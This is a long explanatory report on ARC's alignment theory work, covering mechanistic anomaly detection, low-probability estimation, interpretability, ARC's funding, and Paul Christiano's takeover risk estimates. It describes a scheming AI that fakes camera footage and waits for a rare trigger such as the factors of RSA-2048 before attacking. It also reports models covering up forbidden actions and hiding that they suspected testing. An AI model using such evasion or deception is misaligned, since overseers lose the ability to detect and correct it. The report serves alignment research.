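Even with an explanation, people would need a way to tell that an AI was misbehaving. In mechanistic anomaly detection, a computer checks whether the usual explanation for a good result still applies. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, Matolcsi (2025) imagines a robber who sends a swarm of tiny robots to carry off the diamond. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots the robber's robots down, and the diamond falls back into place. Nothing like this happened in training, but the AI has done its job. Matolcsi couldn't see how a detector could classify this as the usual reason for seeing a diamond and still flag camera tampering. His colleagues also expected some false alarms, but only from outlandish events, while he feared that a new type of drill would be enough to cause one.

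ARC's best idea for telling the two apart was that half-finished tampering would leave the cameras showing different things. A computer would delete half of the AI's planned actions and predict the footage again. If the AI was honestly guarding the diamond, the robber may now steal it, but all the cameras will show that the diamond is gone. If the AI was faking the footage, one camera may show a diamond while another shows an empty pedestal.

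This doesn't obviously work if the AI hires people to do the tampering, because deleting the order to hire them removes all of the tampering at once. It can also make an honest AI look guilty. If the robber attacks the cameras and the AI defends them, deleting half of the AI's actions leaves some cameras undefended, and their footage will differ from that of the others. ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution when Matolcsi left.

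An AI that only pretends to share people's goals may be even harder to catch. It might behave well throughout training because that helps it gain power, then attack for the same reason. A detector that looks for unusual reasons for an AI's behavior could therefore miss the attack.

ARC has since mostly set this work aside, and Christiano describes a different test in comments on his 2026 post. If people asked the estimator how likely a chess program was to win, its answer would fall when the program stopped trying, because the program's efforts help produce its wins. The estimator would never report that the program had stopped trying. People could similarly ask how likely they would be to find something that looked horribly wrong if they investigated an incident. That probability should jump when an AI begins a takeover.

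This test doesn't require anyone to specify when two events count as happening for the same reason. But the AI might arrange things so that an investigation would find nothing, which is the same problem as with the SmartVault's cameras. Christiano suggests asking what people would find if they shut down all the AIs and investigated at the most damning moment. He thinks reliable answers to such questions would provide most of what people want, but that the approach could still fail.

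The estimates would also have to be accurate when the danger is very rare. In *Low probability estimation*, which shares its title with Hilton's talk, Matolcsi imagines an AI that turns dangerous only when a message is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. If each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled messages, multiplying the frequencies gives about an eight in a trillion chance that a message has all three. That figure would be too low if unkind messages are often untrue as well, which they may be, and nobody can learn how often from the model's weights unless the model has learned it.

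A scheming AI could make the problem much worse by choosing its own signal for when to attack. In an example that Matolcsi takes from Christiano, the AI behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. Someday people will have enough computing power to find the factors, and then the AI will attack. Until then, any collection of test messages that people can describe will almost never include the factors, so even a perfect estimate of the danger would be too small to use in training. ARC had no solution to this in 2025. An estimator that could predict what the AI would do *if* it saw the factors might help, but only if someone thought to ask about them.

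### When the finished weights are unreadable

Cryptography gives a more general reason to doubt that anyone can explain a finished network. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, meaning that a program can be scrambled so that it still works but its code is useless to a reader. More exactly, if two programs of the same length give the same output for every input, nobody with realistic computing power can tell which one a scrambled version came from. Winer describes the scrambled program as code that reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs.

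For example, one program might find the largest number in a list by reading through it once, and another by sorting the whole list. An explanation is supposed to include the method, but a reader can't tell which one a program uses once the program has been scrambled.

A neural network is also a program, and if its weights were as unreadable as a scrambled program, analyzing the finished network would be hopeless. Gradient descent may never produce such weights, but a worst-case method has to work even if it does. ARC's theorem about backdoors in arbitrary circuits also suggests that analyzing the finished network could be hopeless in the worst case.

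A scrambled program still has an explanation, which consists of the original program and the steps that scrambled it. Anyone who watched the scrambling could easily write this down, but there is no practical way to find it from the scrambled program alone. Obfuscation therefore casts doubt on Christiano's riskier bet but not on the other one.

This is why ARC wants to monitor training. Whenever the network learned something, a computer would record the new structure and add it to the explanation. If the AI later planned to use a chemical that makes refrigerators work better but destroys the ozone layer, the estimator would also have the information about the ozone layer, even if no human did. The explanation would also include rules of thumb, such as which moves to consider in a certain kind of Go position. Winer says extracting all these facts from the finished network could be completely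 infeasible, but thinks a computer could likely collect them during training.

People sometimes ask Winer if ARC is training a second model that it knows is honest. He calls this "very loosely correct". Developers would still need to train an ordinary network, because that is what learns the facts. They would probably also deploy that network, for economic reasons, after using the estimator to align it.

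The computer has to track training from the beginning, which could be awkward in practice. Matolcsi wondered what would happen if ARC took its finished method to a company that had stopped training models from scratch and was only improving one it had made in 2024. He thought ARC's position was that this could be fatal, and that ARC might have to ask the company to start again. Most training at the time also went into predicting text, long before the model had any particular job. Matolcsi found it very daunting that the computer would have to explain why the model predicts text well, thoroughly enough to later explain anything the model went on to do.

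Nobody has shown that watching helps in this way. Winer doesn't fully understand how this idea relates to his other one, that an explanation might be a list of short programs that could have produced the network. He writes that continued failure to find good small examples would be "a huge red flag".

### What to train the model for

ARC also needs a mathematical function for its estimator to estimate. The function would take what a model does, or perhaps the state of the world afterwards, and score how good it is. It can be far too slow to use in practice, but it has to be well defined. Winer considers finding such a function the most neglected part of ARC's agenda and expects that ARC won't be able to test any answer for years.

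Nobody has written a short set of rules that captures morality, so Winer would have the AI keep its user safe and leave hard questions to the user's future self, much as ARC had suggested in its report on ELK. But an AI could also get a good verdict by influencing the person who gives it. Winer thinks that telling a good world from one that only looks good to the user is a technical problem that ARC's tools would have to deal with.

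A reader of *Returning to ARC* objected that no fact inside a model could settle whether it is aligned, because alignment is a relation between the model, the people it serves, what they mean, the circumstances and the results. Following an instruction to the letter may be helpful in one case and negligent in another, even if the model does the same calculation in both. Judging whether an employee did what a manager wanted requires knowing the purpose of the request, whether the manager was mistaken, who else it affected and whether there was time to ask. A complete account of the employee's brain wouldn't answer those questions. The reader accepted that explanations could help with narrower questions, such as whether a model opened files it shouldn't have or did something irreversible without asking.

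Christiano told another reader that ARC is now working on computations, where every question has a precise meaning. It would then move to events that people can observe and define fairly easily. He calls it philosophically tangled to refer to things that people can't define, such as the presence of a diamond. He would like to identify the diamond's presence as whatever causes the regular pattern in what the cameras and other sensors show. He has some ideas about why this should work, but says they are "far from a complete story".

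The objection is right that the standard has to come from outside the model. ARC's plan allows for this, because people choose the question put to the estimator. When they ask if an investigation would find something horribly wrong, they use their own judgment of what counts as wrong. This approach is most promising for a takeover, which nearly everyone would condemn once they understood it. It helps much less in the case of the manager and the employee, where people could know every fact and still disagree.

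### How mainstream interpretability differs

Researchers in a field called interpretability have long tried to explain neural networks. They usually want explanations that a person can read, whereas ARC only needs ones that a computer can use.

Some of the largest teams have recently given up full explanation as their main goal. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress. Anthropic's team, which had been trying to break networks into parts that people could understand and describe how those parts work together, announced a similar change a year later. It now gives more attention to work that should help with safety immediately or within 6–18 months (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

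One of Lindsey's reasons is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss what a model is planning. Another is that Claude models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and somebody has to investigate why. The third is that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into words is going well.

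*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such translator. One copy of a language model turns an activation into a written description, and another copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions showed that the model sometimes believed people were testing it and didn't say so. But training doesn't directly reward a description for being true, and Lindsey's team doesn't consider such tools reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

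Not everyone has become more pessimistic about full explanation. Cammarata (2026), who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated ideas into the same neuron. A famous neuron in an image model responded to both cats and cars, and he now thinks it was detecting a V shape that they share. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he counted strong positive and strong negative responses separately and estimated that roughly 90% of them served one main function. He didn't yet understand about 2–4% of them.

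Jacob Hilton of ARC replied that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. The two figures are compatible because they measure different things. Someone can know what nearly every neuron responds to and still be unable to predict how often the network will be right. ARC is in roughly this position with its 432-parameter network.

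The change at Anthropic is therefore only weak evidence against ARC's bets. Anthropic's researchers wanted explanations that people could understand, and their difficulties don't show that a computer would fail to build one that people can't read during training. Their wish for results within 18 months reflects a judgment about urgency and is little evidence about whether a full explanation is possible. Still, skilled people with far more resources than ARC spent years on a similar problem and didn't solve it, which should lower confidence that explanations are easy to find.

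That record is relevant to ARC's work, since Christiano calls the most ambitious interpretability research quite similar to ARC's and says people should assess the two in the same way. He thinks ARC's approach is significantly more likely to work, and he doubts that any existing interpretability method could fully explain ARC's tiny networks either. But he considers both programs extremely hard and says he understands why others have chosen something more pragmatic.

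## How did ARC's funding and staff change, and how much went to theory?

ARC received about $20 million in its first four years, but more than half went to work other than theory. Between 2022 and 2024 it also housed an evaluations team, ARC Evals, whose tests of AI models soon cost far more than the theoretical research.

### Who gave the money

ARC and its funders have announced grants from Open Philanthropy, Jaan Tallinn and the FTX Foundation. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose independent assessors evaluate applications and recommend grants. The FTX Foundation was the charity of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022.

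| Funder | Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | March 2022 | $265,000 | General support |
| FTX Foundation | 2022 | $1,250,000 | Not stated; ARC later returned it, less expenses |
| Jaan Tallinn | Second half of 2022 | $2,179,000 | General support |
| Open Philanthropy | November 2022 | $1,250,000 over two years | General support |
| Jaan Tallinn | First half of 2023 | $3,247,000 | Evaluations team only |
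| Jaan Tallinn | 2024 | $197,000 | General support |

Open Philanthropy made its first grant to ARC a month after the ELK contest closed. Holden Karnofsky was then both Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive and ARC's secretary and treasurer, so neither of the funder's two grants reflected an independent judgment of ARC. In November 2025, Open Philanthropy still listed only those two grants.

Tallinn gave the most, about $5.6 million in all, but well over half of that was for the evaluations team. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists no grant to ARC in 2025 or 2026, although it expected to distribute about $64 million in its main 2026 round. ARC may not have applied, so this doesn't show that the assessors turned it down.

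None of the grants that ARC kept was specifically for theory, and general support could pay for either program. When ARC received the March 2022 grant, nearly all the work it had to show was theory, but by the end of that year general support was funding both theorists and testers.

The FTX money paid for neither in the end. ARC wrote in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that the money "morally (if not legally)" belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. ARC found it easy to decide to give up the money because it hadn't spent most of the grant and other supporters were happy to fill the gap. It thought the decision was harder for groups that had already spent their FTX money on projects they would not otherwise have started.

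ARC set the $1.25 million aside, and in 2024 it announced that it had returned the grant to the bankruptcy estate, less legal and administrative expenses. Intellispect, a website that republishes data from charities' tax returns, shows a liability of exactly $1.25 million on ARC's balance sheet at the end of 2022. The liability was gone a year later, which suggests that ARC returned the money in 2023. ARC doesn't appear to have counted the grant as income, so the $20 million total doesn't include it.

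Without the FTX grant, the amounts in the table total $7.1 million, about a third of what ARC received through 2024. Charities must report their large donors to the tax authorities, but the public copies of ARC's returns leave out the names. The public records therefore don't show who gave most of the money, or whether those donors wanted to fund theory, evaluations or both.

*Alignment Research Center*, a page on the donation site Every.org, has separate fundraisers for theory and for METR, the evaluations team's later name. ARC expected to spend the theory fundraiser's money on theory, but warned that all donations through the site were unrestricted. Donors who wanted to restrict a gift of more than $10,000 could write to ARC. The METR fundraiser raised $20,544 from 20 people before it ended, and the theory fundraiser had three supporters.

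### Counting each dollar once

Adding up every grant to ARC in public databases would count some of the money twice. For example, Open Philanthropy recommended a $1.25 million grant in November 2022, but Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, paid it. The grant therefore appears both in Open Philanthropy's list and in Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center*. Granted AI's *Alignment Research Center* gives $1.5 million as the total that ARC received from private foundations, all from one funder. This matches the two Open Philanthropy grants combined, so the total doesn't include another large grant from the same source.

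Cause IQ's *Alignment Research Center* lists a $1,846,000 grant for "General Support of Arc Evals Team" from Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give money away. The Survival and Flourishing Fund describes Tallinn's $3,247,000 grant in almost the same words. The fund sometimes sends grants through other organizations, so the $1,846,000 may be part of Tallinn's grant, or it may have come from a different donor. The evaluations team's total from these grants could therefore be $3.2 million or $5.1 million.

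Cause IQ also lists $1.5 million from Effective Ventures Foundation USA. Effective Ventures was the legal entity for several projects, including the Long-Term Future Fund, so the listing doesn't show whose money it was. Even if both of these payments were separate from the grants in the table, almost half of ARC's income would have no known source.

The largest risk of double counting comes from a single grant that ARC made in 2024. The grant was $4,553,935, about half of ARC's expenses that year, and all but $76,766 of it was cash. Siviq, which also publishes data from charities' tax returns, lists the recipient as Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) and the purpose as a "Program Spin-off". The grant transferred the evaluations team's money from ARC to METR.

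ARC had already counted that money as income when donors gave it, and METR very probably counted it again when ARC passed it on. The two organizations' expenses for 2024 add up to $17.3 million, but only about $12.7 million of that went outside the two organizations. Kindora, a database for fundraisers, dates the transfer to 2025, but the 2024 return lists the same amount to the dollar, so both records describe one payment.

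### What theory cost

US charities above a certain size must publish a yearly tax return called Form 990. ARC's returns divide its spending between theory and evaluations only for 2023 and 2024. The table below gives amounts in millions of dollars. Total spending includes management and fundraising costs, but the figures for the two programs do not.

| Year | Received | Spent | Theory | Evaluations | People employed during the year |
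|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 (from March) | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.11 | None | 2 |
| 2022 | 4.47 | 1.43 | Unknown | Unknown | 8 |
| 2023 | 10.04 | 6.27 | 0.94 | 4.16 | 28 |
| 2024 | 5.22 | 9.05 | 1.88 | 6.64, including 4.55 passed to METR | 38 |

The ELK report cost ARC little. ARC spent $153,352 in all of 2021, including $29,063 on lawyers, according to Siviq. It shared staff and premises with Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. The accounts leave out much of the labor, because Christiano worked 60 hours a week for no salary and Open Philanthropy paid Cotra.

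Christiano, who did the most to shape ARC's theory, also took no salary in 2022 or 2023. Because he was unpaid for ARC's first three years, any comparison in dollars understates the size of the theory program.

In 2022 ARC received three times as much as it spent. Its return lists theory, evaluations and the ELK contest as separate activities but doesn't give the cost of each. At least 44% of the year's spending, about $630,000, clearly went to theory. That total consists of Mark Xu's pay and $262,000 in grants and awards. Intellispect gives Xu's pay as $365,792, more than half of ARC's wage bill, and the grants and awards are close to the total for the contest.

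By 2023, theory made up only 15% of ARC's total spending, while evaluations made up 66%. ARC spent $1.1 million on research contractors alone, more than on the entire theory program. Theory spending may not have fallen, though, since ARC's total spending more than quadrupled from 2022.

ARC's spending on theory doubled in 2024, to $1.9 million. Its total spending exceeded its income by $3.8 million that year because of the transfer to METR. Without the transfer, ARC spent $4.5 million, 42% of it on theory, and had about $700,000 left over. Evaluations still cost slightly more than theory, at $2.1 million, although the evaluations team left in May.

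ARC spent roughly $3.6 million to $4.4 million on theory from 2021 through 2024, which is 21–26% of everything it spent, or 29–35% if the transfer to METR doesn't count as spending. The known amounts for 2021, 2023 and 2024 add up to $2.9 million. In 2022, ARC spent at least the $630,000 for Xu and the awards on theory, and at most its whole budget of $1.4 million.

The range is approximate. ARC spent about $1.7 million on management and fundraising in the years other than 2022, and some of that supported the theorists. It also received donated services and use of facilities worth $709,495 in 2023 and $455,279 in 2024, which its expenses don't include. But the theory program's budget also paid for some experiments. In 2023 these included what ARC called proof-of-concept experiments, and in 2024 they included Wu and Hilton's tests on small transformers.

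The available records also don't establish that donors who wanted theory ended up paying for evaluations. Evaluations cost $10.8 million over 2023 and 2024, including the transfer. Tallinn's restricted grant covers $3.2 million of this, and the Founders Pledge money might cover another $1.8 million. The remaining $5.7 million or more could have come from general support, or from restricted gifts by donors whose names are not public. One small clue is that ARC held $1.1 million in restricted funds at the end of 2023 and none a year later, but its returns don't show what the restrictions were.

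### How many people worked on theory

When the ELK contest opened in January 2022, ARC consisted of Christiano and Xu. Christiano drew no salary, so the two employees reported on ARC's 2021 tax return were most likely Xu and ARC's first research intern, who was hired that year.

After that, the staff totals on ARC's returns are a poor guide to the number of theorists, because they include the evaluations team and count everyone employed at any point in the year. That is why the total peaked at 38 in 2024, even though most of the staff left that year. The returns do, however, give the number of people who joined or visited the theory program.

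| Year | New theory staff | Interns and visitors |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Not given | 1 intern |
| 2022 | Not given | 3 summer interns |
| 2023 | 2 | 5 visiting researchers |
| 2024 | 3 | About 8 visiting researchers |

For most of this period, more people visited the theory program than joined its staff. A visit could last only a few weeks, and *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* describes one such visit in 2025. Counting visitors as staff would therefore greatly exaggerate the program's size.

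No return gives the number of permanent theorists, but the lists of the best-paid staff set a minimum. Six people earned more than $100,000 at ARC in 2024. Five of them, Jacob Hilton, Eric Neyman, Mark Xu, Victor Lecomte and David Matolcsi, worked on theory and earned from about $137,000 to $328,000. Someone hired late in the year could have earned less than $100,000 and been left off the list. A reasonable guess is that five to ten people worked on theory full-time by the end of 2024.

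ARC's theory program therefore had only a handful of people even at its largest. The group that produced the work on heuristic estimators, backdoors and rare outputs published in 2024 was about the size of a university research lab and had an annual budget of less than $2 million.

### How the evaluations team became METR

ARC began testing AI models in 2022 and hired six people for the project that year. Beth Barnes led the work, which was experimental from the start. In 2023 the team developed a first method for evaluating language-model agents on realistic tasks, and tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before their release. It also proposed a framework for preventing harm from such models, which ARC said was gaining substantial support from companies and policymakers.

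In a note in its 2023 return, which Siviq reproduces, ARC said that the evaluations project had grown quickly, accounted for most of ARC's expenses and would become a separate legal entity in 2024. ARC completed the separation in May 2024. By then the evaluations team had published an open-source platform for testing how well AI systems can act on their own, and had helped Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others develop policies for managing risk.

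ARC and METR separated gradually. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* shows that Barnes earned $172,737 from METR in 2024 and $75,637 from a related organization. At least five of her colleagues also had two employers that year. One was Kyle Scott, the treasurer of both organizations, who earned $94,127 from METR's related organization, exactly the amount ARC reported paying him. Adding the 2024 headcounts of ARC and METR therefore counts several people twice. At the end of the year, METR still owed ARC $490,179.

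METR was already much larger than ARC. According to ProPublica, it received $13.6 million in 2024 and spent $8.2 million. Even without the transfer from ARC, it would have received about $9.1 million. ARC received $5.2 million, some of it while the evaluations team was still part of ARC.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund continued to support the testers at METR. In 2024 it recommended $204,000 for METR and $197,000 for ARC. METR then got $120,000 in 2025 and $775,000 in 2026, and the fund pledged up to $1.85 million more over the two years if METR raised money elsewhere.

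ARC's size as a theory organization is much easier to judge after the separation. Before then, most of its money and staff were devoted to experiments, even though people could describe it as a theory group.

### From Christiano to Hilton and back

ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, left in spring 2024. That April, the US government announced that he would be head of AI safety at its new AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department. ARC's tax return lists him as an unpaid board member for at least part of that year, working an average of 15 minutes a week. Karnofsky had already left the board in April 2023.

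Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who was on ARC's research staff by 2023, took over. The 2024 return lists him as president. According to the return, ARC had promoted its executive director from an individual research position without a raise.

ARC depended heavily on Christiano, an unpaid founder, at the beginning, but its theory program didn't shrink when he left. It hired three full-time researchers in 2024, the most in any year for which a figure is available, and set out its research vision in a single document. Under Hilton, ARC later decided to concentrate on matching sampling, and did its work on tiny trained networks and most of its work on wide random ones.

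Christiano returned in 2026 as executive director, and Hilton stayed as vice president of research. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano writes that he will focus mainly on ARC's research agenda for the next six months. He still spends one day a week at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (formerly the AI Safety Institute) and some time advising AI developers. He expects he might return to doing more policy work later.

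### Money and hiring since 2024

ARC ended 2024 with net assets of $3.3 million, including money METR owed it. At that year's rate of spending on theory, this would have lasted less than two years. By mid-2026, however, ARC was offering prizes for better estimation algorithms, and Christiano said it would "likely grow rapidly" within months. It had presumably found more money, but the grant lists of the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Open Philanthropy don't show the source.

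ARC's next tax return, for 2025, should give its first full-year budget as a theory organization since 2021, but it may not settle the question either, since it won't name the donors. Grantable, a fundraising database updated in April 2026, has no ARC figures later than 2024. According to Cause IQ, the tax authorities received the 2022 and 2023 returns each in mid-November of the following year. If ARC kept to that schedule, its 2025 return arrived only in November 2026.

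Christiano advertised two positions when he returned. A chief of staff would manage hiring, operations, communication, funding and nearly everything else except the direction of the research. ARC would hold another round of hiring for researchers within a few months.

The other position was for an automation lead, an engineer who would help ARC hand over as much of its technical work to AI as it could, "as quickly as possible". Christiano writes in *Returning to ARC* that language models can increasingly do this work, but that for now researchers still do it with a lot of AI assistance. The automation lead would build better tools, make ARC's use of AI more systematic and secure access to models and computing power.

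If that succeeds, the number of theorists will become a less useful measure of how much theory ARC does. ARC once spent most of its theory budget on a few people's salaries, but it could then expand its research mainly by buying computing time.

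## Did ARC's founder and funders think alignment was tractable?

ARC's accounts show who paid for some of its work, but not what those funders believed about alignment. ARC counts against the common view that optimists about alignment tend not to support theoretical work, but only if its backers were optimists.

Supporting research on ordinary neural networks doesn't make ARC's founder and funders optimists about alignment, though it may make them all look "prosaic-leaning". In the 2016 essay that Morgan S revisited on its tenth anniversary, Christiano wrote that "we wouldn't know how to align such an AGI", meaning an AI with general human-level abilities.

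### What Christiano's numbers cover

In *AMA*, a question-and-answer session from the year he founded ARC, Christiano saw a reasonable chance that alignment would not be "super-hard" but that people would still fail at it by doing a poor job when it mattered most. He thought the best protection was for strong teams to use the best existing methods on the newest models. So he was already recommending practical work to other people when he started a theory group.

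His later estimates are easy to misread because they answer different questions.

| Date | What might happen | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AI takes over, with no fixed deadline | 22% |
| 2023 | Humanity irreversibly ruins its future within ten years of building powerful AI | 46% |
| 2026, on returning to ARC | Existing alignment methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman | 20–30% |
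| September 2026 | People lose control of AI, catastrophically and irreversibly | 4% within one year, 15% within three |
| November 2026 | AI takes over within three years | "High risk" |
| November 2026 | The same, if developers go as fast as they can | About 50% |
| November 2026 | AI takes over within one year | Nearer 10% than 1% |

*Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* reproduces the 2023 figures. The 22% chance of AI takeover combines a 15% chance that AI systems built by humans take over and a 7% chance that those systems don't take over but build smarter ones that do.

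*Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* shows that the 46% also includes a 9% chance that most humans die without a takeover, for example in a more destructive war, and a 15% chance of other permanent mistakes, such as creating a lasting dystopia. Quoting 46% as Christiano's estimate of the chance that alignment will fail would more than double his figure.

His overall probability of a takeover in *Returning to ARC*, also roughly 20–30%, is almost the same as his figure from 2023. In between, he changed his estimate of how soon it might happen.

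Christiano told the audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). He meant that AI systems would be in charge as humans are today, and that a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one trying to stop the US military. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, adds that Christiano found it hard to say what "high" meant. The "coin flip" in several headlines was his estimate of the risk if AI is developed as rapidly as possible. He hoped the real risk was lower because he hoped governments would slow development.

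*OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved” in One Year* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes another figure from the lectures, a "maybe 20 percent" chance within a year of any misalignment problem bad enough to stop people going about their lives. This includes collateral damage, so the figure can be higher than his estimate for a takeover.

These statements don't clearly contradict each other, because many people would call a 15% chance of losing control of the world within three years a high risk. The increase from 4% to about 10% for one year is also less dramatic than it looks. Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel only that the risk was more like 10% than 1%, and 4% is a little closer to 10% than to 1% as a ratio. He probably did become more worried, though. Constantin reports that he pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had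 produced in about a month.

The November statements are harder to reconcile with the overall figure of 20–30%. If the risk is about 10% in the first year and, as he said in Toronto, much of the three-year risk comes later, the three-year total might be around 20%, which would leave little for the years afterwards. Either he expects the dangerous period to be mostly over by 2030, or his overall estimate has gone up since he wrote the post. His numbers aren't precise enough to tell which. In 2023 he warned that he might say 50% one day and 33% or 66% on another.

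### Is he a tractability optimist?

A one-year estimate depends on how soon powerful AI arrives as well as how hard it is to align. Christiano told Patel there was perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year if nobody slowed down. Someone who came to believe that would have to expect much of the total risk to fall in the next few years, even if their view of alignment hadn't changed. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016, apart from the timing.

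Christiano's comments on the 2023 figures are more useful evidence. In reply to a reader who thought a takeover was almost certain without radical social change, he guessed the chance was about 50% even if nobody made any policy effort to prevent one. He thought companies might solve the problem because they wanted a good product, or because their employees and leaders were moderately concerned. He said it was "quite unclear" how hard the problem was, and he had little sympathy for people who were sure it would be hard or sure it would be easy.

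By 2026 Christiano thought a takeover fairly likely even if existing methods were good enough in principle, because developers might use them badly. One reader of *Returning to ARC* asked how that fitted a total risk of only 20–30%. Christiano answered that he had meant only that success wouldn't be "a cakewalk". He added that if existing methods broke down, people might still agree not to build AI they couldn't control.

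As an invented example, suppose existing methods have a 25% chance of breaking down, and half of those cases end in a takeover. Suppose also that in 15% of the cases where the methods could have worked, developers fail badly enough to cause a takeover. The total risk of takeover is then about 24%, and nearly half of it comes from poor use of adequate methods. A split like this would explain why Christiano thinks a technical person should by default work on making existing methods succeed.

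Christiano sounded much bleaker in one sentence of his September statement, where he wrote that if people build superintelligence without "more robust alignment", he expects them to lose control of it for good. But he also believes developers could push existing methods much harder, so "more robust alignment" doesn't have to mean a new theory. In the same statement, he said he was joining OpenAI's board because he believed it could significantly reduce the risk if it rose to the occasion.

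Christiano is therefore optimistic, though not confident, that the technical problem is tractable. His optimism is weaker if "achievable effort" includes getting everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic to want a pause. In November he wanted companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect them from theft. Constantin reports that he thought this could take six to 12 months and admitted that few people agreed with him. He thought a pause was reasonably likely if everyone at the two companies wanted one.

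### Open Philanthropy on both sides of the grant

Open Philanthropy published a few lines about each of its two grants. In March 2022 it described ARC as developing alignment strategies "that can be adopted by industry today and scaled to future machine learning systems". In November it mentioned techniques that could work in existing systems and "effectively scale up to future systems".

Both notices fit the label "prosaic-leaning". They don't mention theory, worst cases or ELK, and they would suit an organization that only ran experiments. They also closely resemble ARC's own description of its mission at the time, so they may not reflect an independent opinion. Neither indicates how likely Open Philanthropy thought ARC was to succeed, or how hard it thought alignment was.

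Two Open Philanthropy staff members left more evidence. Holden Karnofsky, the co-chief executive, was on ARC's board, and Ajeya Cotra, who worked for him, co-wrote the ELK report.

Karnofsky liked the worst-case method because researchers could expect to make some progress every day, in the form of new proposals and counterexamples. Someone could prefer this way of doing theory for that reason while thinking alignment was nearly hopeless or nearly solved. He also said it wasn't clear how relevant the ELK problem would be in practice. In the same post he called Anthropic's experimental work on the inner mechanics of language models "some of the most important work going on in AI research". He had personal ties to both kinds of research and didn't treat support for one as a reason to neglect the other.

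Karnofsky did not think the danger was especially small. *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023) puts Christiano's estimate of the danger at 10–20% and Karnofsky's at 50%, though the second number answered only "a somewhat related question". In *High-level hopes for AI alignment* (December 2022), Karnofsky explained why he still thought things could go well. People might learn to inspect AI systems' inner workings, keep the systems limited, or use them to check one another, and none of these hopes depended on a worst-case solution to ELK.

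Cotra also favored experiments. In March 2021 she published *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, which urged researchers to practice on existing models that could already outperform their human supervisors at some task. Nine months later she co-authored a report that reasoned from hypothetical thefts and counterexamples, so she evidently saw a use for theory as well as experiments.

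These ties make the grants weaker evidence that anyone chose worst-case theory on its merits. If a foundation with no connection to ARC had picked it over a dozen other groups, that would be a decent sign that the method impressed an informed outsider. But Open Philanthropy had a co-chief executive who helped to govern ARC and a staff member who had helped write the only technical report ARC had published before the first grant. People tend to think well of their own projects and colleagues. Neither notice mentions the connection.

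But the ties also gave Open Philanthropy much better information about the research than most funders have, because Cotra had worked through the proposals and the ways they failed. Karnofsky may have joined the board because he already thought the research was promising, in which case that belief explains both the board seat and the grant.

Cotra's authorship is better evidence of belief than the money, because writing a long technical report takes time that a grantmaker could spend on other work, whereas $265,000 was a small grant for Open Philanthropy. Her work on the report shows that at least one person there took the problem seriously, but not that the organization preferred theory to experiments.

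### Jaan Tallinn and the people who advise his fund

Tallinn, ARC's largest publicly named donor, is the hardest to describe as an optimist. He has said that he became interested in AI risk by reading essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI. *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* puts Yudkowsky's estimate of the danger above 90%. Tallinn later co-founded two existential-risk organizations, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute. In March 2023 he signed the institute's open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

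In his published philanthropic priorities, he has since favored restraints on AI development, including speed limits, data center certification, liability laws and a global off-switch. Someone could want these because alignment needs more time, without thinking it is impossible, but they would have less reason to want an off-switch if they expected ordinary effort to be enough. He began supporting ARC before he signed the letter, so his views may have changed in between.

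The grants are little evidence of his opinions, because independent assessors recommend them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says that its funders' priorities guide the assessors but do not bind them. The assessors change regularly and sometimes support work outside those priorities. An assessor who admired ELK could have recommended ARC's general support, and a different assessor could have recommended the larger grant to its evaluations team.

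The fund's 2026 recommendations were varied. They included $1,017,000 of Tallinn's money for PauseAI Global, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, and $1,305,000 for the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts. But he also gave $369,000 to Timaeus and $250,000 to Simplex, two groups that use mathematics to study what neural networks learn.

If Tallinn is pessimistic about alignment, his support for ARC fits the common view that pessimists are the ones who fund theory, and his millions are not evidence that optimists do. Over half of that money went to evaluations rather than theory.

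### People who expect alignment to be easy

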